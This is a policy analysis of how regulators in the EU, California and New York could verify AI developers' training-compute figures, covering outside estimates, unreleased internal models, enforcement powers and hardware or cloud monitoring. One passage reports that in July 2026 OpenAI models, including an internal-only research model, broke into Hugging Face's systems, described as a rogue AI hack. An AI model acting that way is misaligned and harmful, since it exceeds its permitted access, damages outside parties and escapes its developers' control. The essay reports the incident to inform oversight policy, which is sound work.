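Most recent closed models have neither a disclosure nor an estimate. In the Our World in Data article *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Hannah Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Daniel Bachler (2026) call on AI companies to publish their models' training compute. They note that most figures in their chart of notable models are Epoch's indirect estimates, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more. That margin applies to Epoch's weakest confidence label, and many of the estimates are more accurate.

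The gaps in the chart are a bigger problem than the errors. Ritchie (2026) writes in her summary of *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the models are missing because researchers can't produce even a rough estimate. Most of the missing models are frontier models. On a second chart, a timeline of the leading models, none has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has any estimate. Epoch's mid-2025 list was much more complete, with estimates for 25 of its 33 models.

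Several kinds of evidence have become scarcer or less useful at the same time:

- Developers of closed models rarely publish the number of parameters or the amount of training data. McCandlish acknowledged that even Anthropic's limited disclosure has a competitive cost.
- Epoch doesn't infer compute from the scores of reasoning models, and reasoning is now a standard feature of leading models.
- The curves that relate scores to compute have gone out of date.
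- The largest companies have so many chips that their hardware no longer rules out much.
- When a company keeps training an existing model, the evidence about a new release may cover only the latest addition.

Outsiders had a detailed leak for GPT-4 and remarks about cost for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. For the 2026 Claude models, they have only an upper limit that applies to most of the models, with no list of which ones it covers.

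Ritchie and her colleagues want the figures for reasons beyond regulation. AI progress comes partly from more compute and partly from better methods, which they call "know-how". Chip factories, power supplies and local opposition can limit growth in compute, but don't limit know-how in the same way. If most recent progress came from know-how, AI could keep improving quickly even if companies struggled to build more data centres. Bachler and his co-authors compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when it mattered whether growth came from people working longer hours or from better machines.

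Anthropic's statement supports the know-how explanation, at least for its own models. But it gives only an upper limit on compute, so it can't show how much each factor contributed. Models trained with 9 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP would both satisfy "no more than 10^26", but the second would need algorithms 4.5 times as efficient to match the first.

Published figures might not be comparable. Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's newsletter, commented that companies could calculate their totals in different ways and that operations on different chips aren't worth the same. The first point is correct, since the EU and California have different counting rules. But judging by Epoch's comparison of hardware and architecture methods, or by a plausible disagreement about which stages to include, the totals would usually differ by much less than a factor of 30. A company could reduce the difference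 further by stating which stages it counted. Differences between chips affect cost and training time, but the EU counts every floating-point operation equally.

Ritchie argues that companies could publish the totals immediately, since they already need them for regulatory reporting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent". So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred other measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three, including how a company allocates its compute. That breakdown would help forecasters, who have to guess what share goes into training released models. It wouldn't give the size of any one run unless the company also disclosed its total compute and how many models it trained.

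### Models that nobody has released

Public trackers start with announcements, so they can't list a model that its developer keeps secret. Even if the model becomes known, there may be no specifications, prices or public test scores to estimate its compute from.

The loss data showed four such models in 2026, three at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. 机器之心 gives these figures for Anthropic, with the company's strongest released model for comparison.

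| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 (released) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

By September, Anthropic had an internal model that scored higher than Fable 5.2. Kaplan confirmed that the strongest model the company uses internally is the internal model with the lowest loss. These could be three models or three stages of the same training run. Anthropic's statement about 10^26 concerns released models, so it doesn't cover them. Nesov suspects that the strongest is a new run with better algorithms, not a larger model.

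An internal model can cause harm outside the company that made it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's later technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). That model would not have appeared in a public count, whatever its training compute.

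It is unclear whether the EU's rules apply to an unreleased model. In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (虎嗅网, 2026), Zhang Ying argues that they may not. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use. Together, these definitions make the duties on testing, documentation and incident reporting depend on release. Zhang considers this a structural gap in a law designed for finished products.

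The Commission can on its own initiative designate a model as posing systemic risk, but Zhang considers it unsettled whether all the provider's duties would then apply to tests before release.

Andrš argues the opposite, that the Act may cover models a company uses only internally. Recital 97 in the Act's preamble gives this view some support. Under that recital, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that some internal uses could bring a model within the rules. For example, a model that writes much of the code for a commercial product might be essential to providing it. The argument could become more important as companies use AI to develop its successors, a concern Andrš also raises.

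But a recital can only help interpret the Act and can't override the definitions in its articles. OpenAI could reply that a research model isn't essential to any product, even if the company learns from it. The strongest counterargument would be that the break-in affected people's rights, and showing this would require evidence of whose data or accounts the model reached.

The Commission could also rely on its rule that one large pretraining run makes one model. If OpenAI made the research model from a run that had already produced a commercial release, the Commission could argue that the internal version was part of a model already on the market. That argument would fail if the research model came from a separate run, so outsiders would need to know the model's training history as well as its compute to tell whether it applies.

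An internal model may affect the market without adding much to any legal total. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, keeps it private and distils it into a smaller commercial model. The guidelines leave the parent model's training compute out of the distilled model's total, so the smaller model could stay below 10^25 FLOP. If the Act doesn't cover the internal model, the EU's count would never include the 10^27 FLOP run.

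California's threshold applies from the start of training, whether or not the model is released. Even so, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI break-in, and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, calls this a mistake.

According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on a compute threshold of 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This would imply that the models involved were below 10^26, but McCandlish also acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. The incident may also have been outside regulation because SB 53 makes a loss of control over a frontier model reportable only if it causes death or injury. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 might bring OpenAI's research model within the law, but it wouldn't make a break-in without injuries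 reportable under that provision.

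## Whether outside estimates can replace developers' reports in enforcement

The EU and the American states rely on developers to disclose that they have crossed a compute threshold. The usefulness of outside estimates depends on how well regulators can check those disclosures themselves.

### How the EU can check a report

The AI Office is the only body that can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Its formal powers began on 2 August 2026. The most useful one for checking compute is the Article 91 power to request information. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs an online guide to the Act, says the Commission can ask for the technical documentation that providers must keep, or for any other information it needs. Under Annex XI, that documentation includes the computational resources used for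 training. The Commission can therefore ask for a compute figure even if the provider never notified it of the model.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API (a software connection to the model) or other technical means, including source code. This access would be less useful for estimating training compute than for assessing capabilities. Evaluators with access to the weights could count the parameters, but they couldn't tell from finished weights how many tokens the developer trained on, so the Commission needs the developer's records for that.

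The European Commission can't simply collect developers' training records. Orrick (2024) pointed out that the AI Act gives the Commission no direct power to inspect, interview or take statements, unlike the EU's laws on digital services and digital markets. The exception is when the Commission acts as a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that polices products on sale. Christoph writes that the Digital Omnibus, then still a proposal, would give the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. That would cover a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model, but it is unclear whether powers over the chatbot would extend to the model's training records.

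Under Article 90, the scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act by sending a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. According to the Future of Life Institute, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The panel can also have the Commission request information on its behalf. The panel has no training records of its own, so outside estimates are an obvious starting point for an alert about compute.

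The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the relevant provisions of the Act, mishandling an information request, ignoring a required measure or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failures over information and access, but Article 101 sets the same limit for all four grounds. Article 101 doesn't list failure to notify separately. The Future of Life Institute considers it highly plausible that "the relevant provisions" include the notification duty, though nobody has tested this.

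A false answer to the Commission is therefore punishable in itself. A provider that hid a model and then received a formal question about its compute would have to admit the omission or risk a second infringement. Even an inaccurate outside estimate can create this pressure if it leads the Commission to ask.

### The first requests

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports that the requests of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described their contents two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders,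 and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said it had written to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered its informal questions. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The lack of a request therefore doesn't show that the Commission thinks a company's models are below the threshold.

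The Commission did not identify the recipients, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. 虎嗅网 names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but the Commission hasn't confirmed this. None of the three companies immediately answered Euractiv's questions.

None of the public accounts mentions training compute. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests also covered how companies train their models. That could include compute, but it could equally refer to the questions about training data. Mätzler says the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office must therefore have had some way to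 identify those providers, presumably from notifications and its earlier contacts. Nothing public shows that it checked the compute figures behind the classification.

The European Commission's requests come before any formal investigation. If a company doesn't reply, Euractiv reports, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to answer it. The Commission's document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as its "first tool of choice". The Commission has held these talks with providers since 2025 and may use its formal powers when they are insufficient.

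The AI Office has few people for this work. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for every company that received a request. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. By October, the Commission faced criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The office can also draw on outsiders. A pool of experts from around the world worked with it for about nine months on how to classify models (JRC, 2025).

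### The missing official list

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires. Its page on Article 52 includes the duty to publish the list and links to the guidelines, but not to a list. The article sets no deadline for publishing it.

An outsider who thinks a model is above 10^25 FLOP can't currently tell whether its provider has notified the Commission. An official list would be useful even without compute figures, because trackers could at least compare it with their own lists and identify the models missing from it.

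But a missing model wouldn't prove a breach. The tracker's estimate could be too high, or the Commission could have accepted the provider's argument that the model poses no systemic risk. The model might not be on the EU market, or it might be a new version of one already on the list, which the Commission would treat as the same model. The provider might also still be within the grace period for older models, which covers nearly all the models on Epoch's mid-2025 list.

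### What US developers have to file

California has no equivalent of the EU's notification requirement. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations doesn't have to tell the state, and the reports and frameworks that SB 53 requires don't have to include a compute figure.

A company that publishes a framework under SB 53 has in effect accepted that the law covers it. If a company publishes nothing, it may never have crossed the threshold or may be ignoring the law. California's attorney general, who enforces the penalties, would need the company's records to find out which.

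Starting in January 2027, New York will require a little more, as large frontier developers will have to file disclosure statements, though again without a compute figure. Outsiders can then see that a company is missing from the state's public list of filers, but they will have to estimate both its compute and its revenue to judge whether it should be on the list.

Outside estimates could be more useful in the states than in the EU. The AI Office can compare an estimate with the provider's own figure in its notification, but California has no such figure, so an estimate could be the first number its officials see.

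### Finding a developer that has not reported

Outside estimates are best suited to finding developers that should have reported but haven't, because even a probability well below 50% that a model exceeds the threshold can justify questioning its developer.

Outside estimates are more useful for companies that the Commission doesn't already deal with, because it is more likely to overlook them. Several of the largest US companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Commission has been talking to providers for more than a year. Epoch's list also included Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Aramco's Metabrain, and its doubtful cases included the video generators Kling and Seedance. A tracker that searches leaderboards in several languages can bring such models to the Commission's attention, although someone would still have to establish that they are general-purpose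 models on the EU market.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened three ways for outsiders to pass on what they find: a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on other companies' models. The Future of Life Institute thinks downstream providers are especially well placed to complain because they receive technical documentation from the model's developer. But an employee would usually have the best evidence on compute, because someone who has seen the training logs can report the actual figure, which outsiders can't recover from test scores.

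Regulators may not need estimates even for this task. Few companies can afford a training run of 10^25 operations, and the AI Office has already written to more than 30 firms at once. It could ask every company with enough chips for the training compute of each of its models. That would be more reliable than choosing companies by their benchmark scores, and probably not much more work. Estimates would then mainly help with companies that the AI Office hadn't thought to ask.

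### Classifying a model and contradicting a report

An estimate far enough above the threshold is sufficient to classify a model. Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would still be above 10^25 if the estimate were 40 times too high. The margin needed depends on the evidence behind the estimate. The second column of the table gives the lowest estimate that would put a model above 10^25 with 95% confidence, based on the error ranges for Epoch's labels and for benchmark imputation.

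The other two columns concern a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. The guidelines' 30% margin would allow a true figure of up to about 1.2 × 10^25. The third column gives the lowest outside estimate that would show, again with 95% confidence, that the true figure is above that margin. The last column gives the chance that an outside estimate would be at least that high if the model had really used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the reported amount.

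| Evidence for the estimate | Needed to place the model above 10^25 | Needed to contradict a report of 9 × 10^24 | Chance of exposing the false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision label | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 41% |
| Benchmark imputation | 5.1 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 24% |
| Low-precision label | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 16% |
| Speculative label | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 12% |

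These figures are based on the assumption that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Correcting for small models being more numerous would raise the estimates needed even further.

A provider could understate its compute by a factor of three and probably escape detection, even if outsiders had fairly good evidence. An understatement of 50% would be almost impossible to detect. Outsiders could expose a company that reported a tenth or a hundredth of the true figure, but such a company would be taking a large risk for little benefit. A dishonest provider has most to gain when the true figure is slightly above the threshold and a small understatement brings it below, and outside estimates are least able to detect that kind of false report.

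Combining several estimates of the same model would help only if their errors were independent. These estimates tend to rely on the same leaked details, test scores or price lists, so their errors are similar. Even if the errors were independent, an outsider would need nearly 40 imputed estimates to match the 30% margin, if that margin is treated as a 90% range.

An outside estimate can still give a regulator reason to ask how the provider reached its figure. If the estimate is five times the reported figure, the Commission can ask which training stages the provider counted, what utilisation it assumed and how many tokens it used. The answers might show that the provider left out reinforcement learning, or that the outsider assumed too large a model.

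### Proving a breach

To fine a provider for failing to notify, the Commission would have to establish the amount of training compute and also show that the model is general-purpose, that the Act applies to it, that the provider knew the model would meet the condition, and that two weeks had passed without a notification. An outside estimate is evidence only of the amount of compute, and it can't show when the provider knew.

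The burden of proof doesn't make up for this weakness. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the provider has to argue otherwise, but it doesn't presume that a model is above 10^25 FLOP because an outsider thinks so. In EU competition law, where the Commission also investigates and fines companies, it has to prove the infringement, and the EU's courts would probably expect the same here. Orrick notes that providers also have the right to be heard before the Commission takes a decision, and a provider could use that right to produce training records that contradict the estimate.

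The provider would also have a good argument about method, because the guidelines let it choose which one to use. If an outsider estimated 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP from hardware and the provider calculated 9 × 10^24 from the model's architecture, both could have done the work competently, and the provider would have broken no rule by reporting the lower figure.

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk under Annex XIII without proving that its training compute passed 10^25 FLOP. An outside estimate could form part of the case for designation, along with evidence about the model's capabilities and number of users. An estimate might therefore help bring a model under the Act's heavier duties even if it is far too weak to justify fining the provider for not reporting the model.

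To penalize a company for failing to publish a framework, California would have to prove that the company is a large frontier developer. Its revenue may be easier to establish than its compute. If the two sides disagreed about which operations SB 53 counts, even perfect records might not settle the case until a court interpreted the definition.

### Arguments over wider use

The main argument for giving outside estimates a larger role is that they don't come from the companies under supervision. Martino Lena writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions and disclosures that providers partly control. The article is about safety decisions, but the problem also applies to compute, since the provider chooses the method and assumptions and reports the result.

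Outside trackers usually still depend on developers for good evidence. Epoch's estimate for Mistral Large relied on a remark by the company's chief executive, and its estimate for Grok-3 used statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Estimates based on test scores rely least on the developer, but they are also among the least accurate.

Estimates also let the public question the regulator. The Commission receives compute figures that it doesn't have to publish, and it hasn't yet published even the names of the models. Without Epoch's database, journalists and legislators would have little basis for asking why a particular company had no duties. This is a good reason for trackers to continue, whatever legal weight their figures have. But a public estimate can also damage a company unfairly. The estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4.x models was probably at least three times too high. Anyone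 who used it to accuse Anthropic of omitting a frontier model from its filings would probably have been wrong.

Small regulators may gain the most from outside estimates. A state office with a few employees can't estimate the compute of every new model, and a public database costs it nothing. But the organisation that runs the database has no duty to keep it complete. Epoch, for example, stopped updating its list of models above 10^25 in mid-2025. A state that wanted to depend on such a list would need to pay for it, or at least agree with the organisation on which models to include and how quickly to add them.

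Critics of wider use can point out that estimates depend on clues that companies provide voluntarily. A developer that doesn't want outsiders to estimate its compute can stop publishing parameter counts and discussing costs. Many already have, and about half of the notable models now have no estimate. Large data centres are harder to hide, because they need land, permits and a power supply, and suppliers often announce their sales. But this evidence shows only a company's total capacity, not the size of any one training run.

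Enforcement based on outside estimates could also be unfair. Suppose two companies each train a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The first publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, so anyone can calculate that its model is above the EU's threshold. The second publishes nothing. Even if a tracker guesses the right figure for the second model, it can label the estimate only as speculative, which implies a 73% chance that the model is above the threshold. A regulator that acted only on confident estimates would pursue the more open company and leave the other alone, which would give other developers a reason to publish less.

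The simplest remedy is for the AI Office to send its first questions about compute to the companies that have published least. Christoph notes that the Commission already plans something similar, since companies that haven't signed the code of practice can expect more information requests. Under a stricter rule, regulators could presume that a company that doesn't disclose its compute is at the top of the estimated range until it shows otherwise. That would remove the advantage of secrecy, but it would probably require new legislation, and where estimates are speculative it would cover many models far below the threshold.

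### Publishing the figure

The most direct alternative to estimating training compute is for developers to publish it, as Ritchie and her colleagues want. Employees, competitors and trackers could then compare the published figure with what they know, although publication wouldn't prove it correct. A company would also have to defend one figure in public instead of giving it only to officials.

A developer might object that disclosing a model's exact training compute would reveal the company's costs or the efficiency of its methods. It could reveal less by giving a range, such as more than 10^25 but less than 10^26 operations, which is enough to show whether the model exceeds the legal thresholds in the EU and the US. The EU's official list would provide nearly the same information if the Commission published it. A range would be too imprecise for researchers who want to measure how quickly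 algorithms improve, and a company near a boundary would still have to decide which side to report.

It would also help to agree on what a training-compute figure includes. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard way to measure training compute. They didn't think the exact method was critical, because the compute of the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. That was reasonable for identifying frontier models, but for a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the choice of method can decide whether the law's heavier duties apply.

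### Auditing the records

An auditor with access to the developer's records could estimate training compute much more accurately than any outsider. The logs show how many chips ran and for how long, and the training configuration gives the number of parameters and tokens. The auditor could calculate the total both ways and ask about any large difference. The auditor could also check the result against cloud invoices and electricity bills, which the developer doesn't write.

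The main risk is that the developer shows the auditor only some of its training runs. To find a missing run, the auditor would have to account for all the developer's computing, including experiments and serving users. This is much more work than checking one model, but only the full accounting would reveal a model nobody had reported.

No law yet requires an audit of this kind, though Illinois's annual audit, which starts in 2028, comes closest. 虎嗅网 describes such audits, together with assessments of internal use, as an indirect way for US states to supervise training, because the main disclosure duties still depend on deployment. The audit is the natural place to check which models a company has treated as frontier models. But unless the auditor examines the compute figures behind that decision, the audit could confirm only that the company followed its framework for the models it chose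 to include.

Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, and that Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Staff on site could see training runs as they happened instead of reconstructing them later. But embedded evaluators would normally study a model's behaviour, so they would help measure training compute only if their agreement gave them access to the training logs.

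### Reports from cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, so the company that owns the data centre has its own record of what they used. Heim and Koessler consider this an advantage of compute thresholds, because a cloud provider can verify the amount of computing without revealing the developer's methods. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, would have made some use of this by requiring companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Ansari argues that the order showed such reporting is practical, even if nobody tested its accuracy against companies trying to evade it.

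Ansari's April 2026 review finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' own compute figures. None has an independent technical way to verify that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. The AI Office has since gained the power to demand documents, but these are still the developer's own account. Ansari rates the readiness of 20 possible mechanisms, including five for monitoring.

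| Mechanism | Readiness, according to Ansari | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Available now | They exclude developers' own data centres and don't combine use across providers |
| Software that recognises AI training | Available now if customers cooperate, otherwise near-term | Customers could disguise their work |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers could split their work between providers |
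| Monitoring electricity use | Available now for rough detection | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Counters built into chips | Needs research and development | No working prototype designed for regulators |

Billing records are the most promising of these sources because they already exist. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. At 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, 10^25 operations take about 7 million H100-hours, so a warning at half that threshold would come after about 3.5 million. The cloud company wouldn't need to see the customer's data or code.

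The records would still leave some uncertainty. The same 7 million chip-hours could represent 7.5 × 10^24 operations at 30% utilisation, or 2.5 × 10^25 at 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. A customer may also use the chips for experiments or for serving users. But the roughly threefold range between these figures is much narrower than the range for most outside estimates, and the regulator could reduce it by asking the developer for the utilisation and number format.

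The biggest gap is that some developers own their data centres. Google supplies most of its own computing, so a report from its cloud division would still be a self-report. Meta and xAI have also built their own large clusters. These three companies trained ten of the 33 models on Epoch's list.

Software that recognises AI training could help identify which customers need a closer look, but it is less suited to proving that training took place. Ansari cites classifiers that were right 95% of the time across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Even that accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 large jobs are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job. It would flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 of the others, so more than four in five alarms would be false. Accuracy also falls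 when a customer spreads the work across several providers.

### Electricity meters and counters on chips

A regulator could also look for large training runs by their electricity use. BLOOM, an openly published language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. A run of 10^25 operations over 100 days would need about 2,900 H100 chips at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run would use about 4 megawatts.

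That is hard to notice at a large data centre. The outside estimate for Claude Mythos, for example, was based on an assumed 300 megawatts of chips. A run of 10^26 operations over the same period would draw about 41 megawatts and be easier to find, so power monitoring suits the US threshold better than the EU's. Infrared images from aircraft or satellites could also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. Neither method shows what the chips are calculating, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training.

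Counting operations on the chips would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record floating-point operations. Ansari considers these the cheapest basis for a regulatory meter, but the weakest against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them to find faults and their software can be altered. They could still be adequate for checking cooperative companies under domestic law.

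Other designs would be harder to tamper with. One spreads up to 10,000 security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, across a chip. Together they would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. Disabling a few blocks wouldn't defeat the system, but each is physically exposed. Another design puts a single "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but a single failure could disable it, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip.

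Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to make them widespread enough. If work started now, a regulator could expect to begin relying on them sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, many older chips would still be in use, and the EU's 10^25 threshold may have changed several times.

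Even with counters on chips, a regulator would still need the developer's records. Like other hardware records, a counter's readings would include operations that the guidelines allow providers to leave out. They wouldn't show which model the chip was training, whether the developer later discarded that model, or whether another model had generated private training data on different chips. Someone would have to match the readings to the developer's training logs to calculate the total that the law requires.
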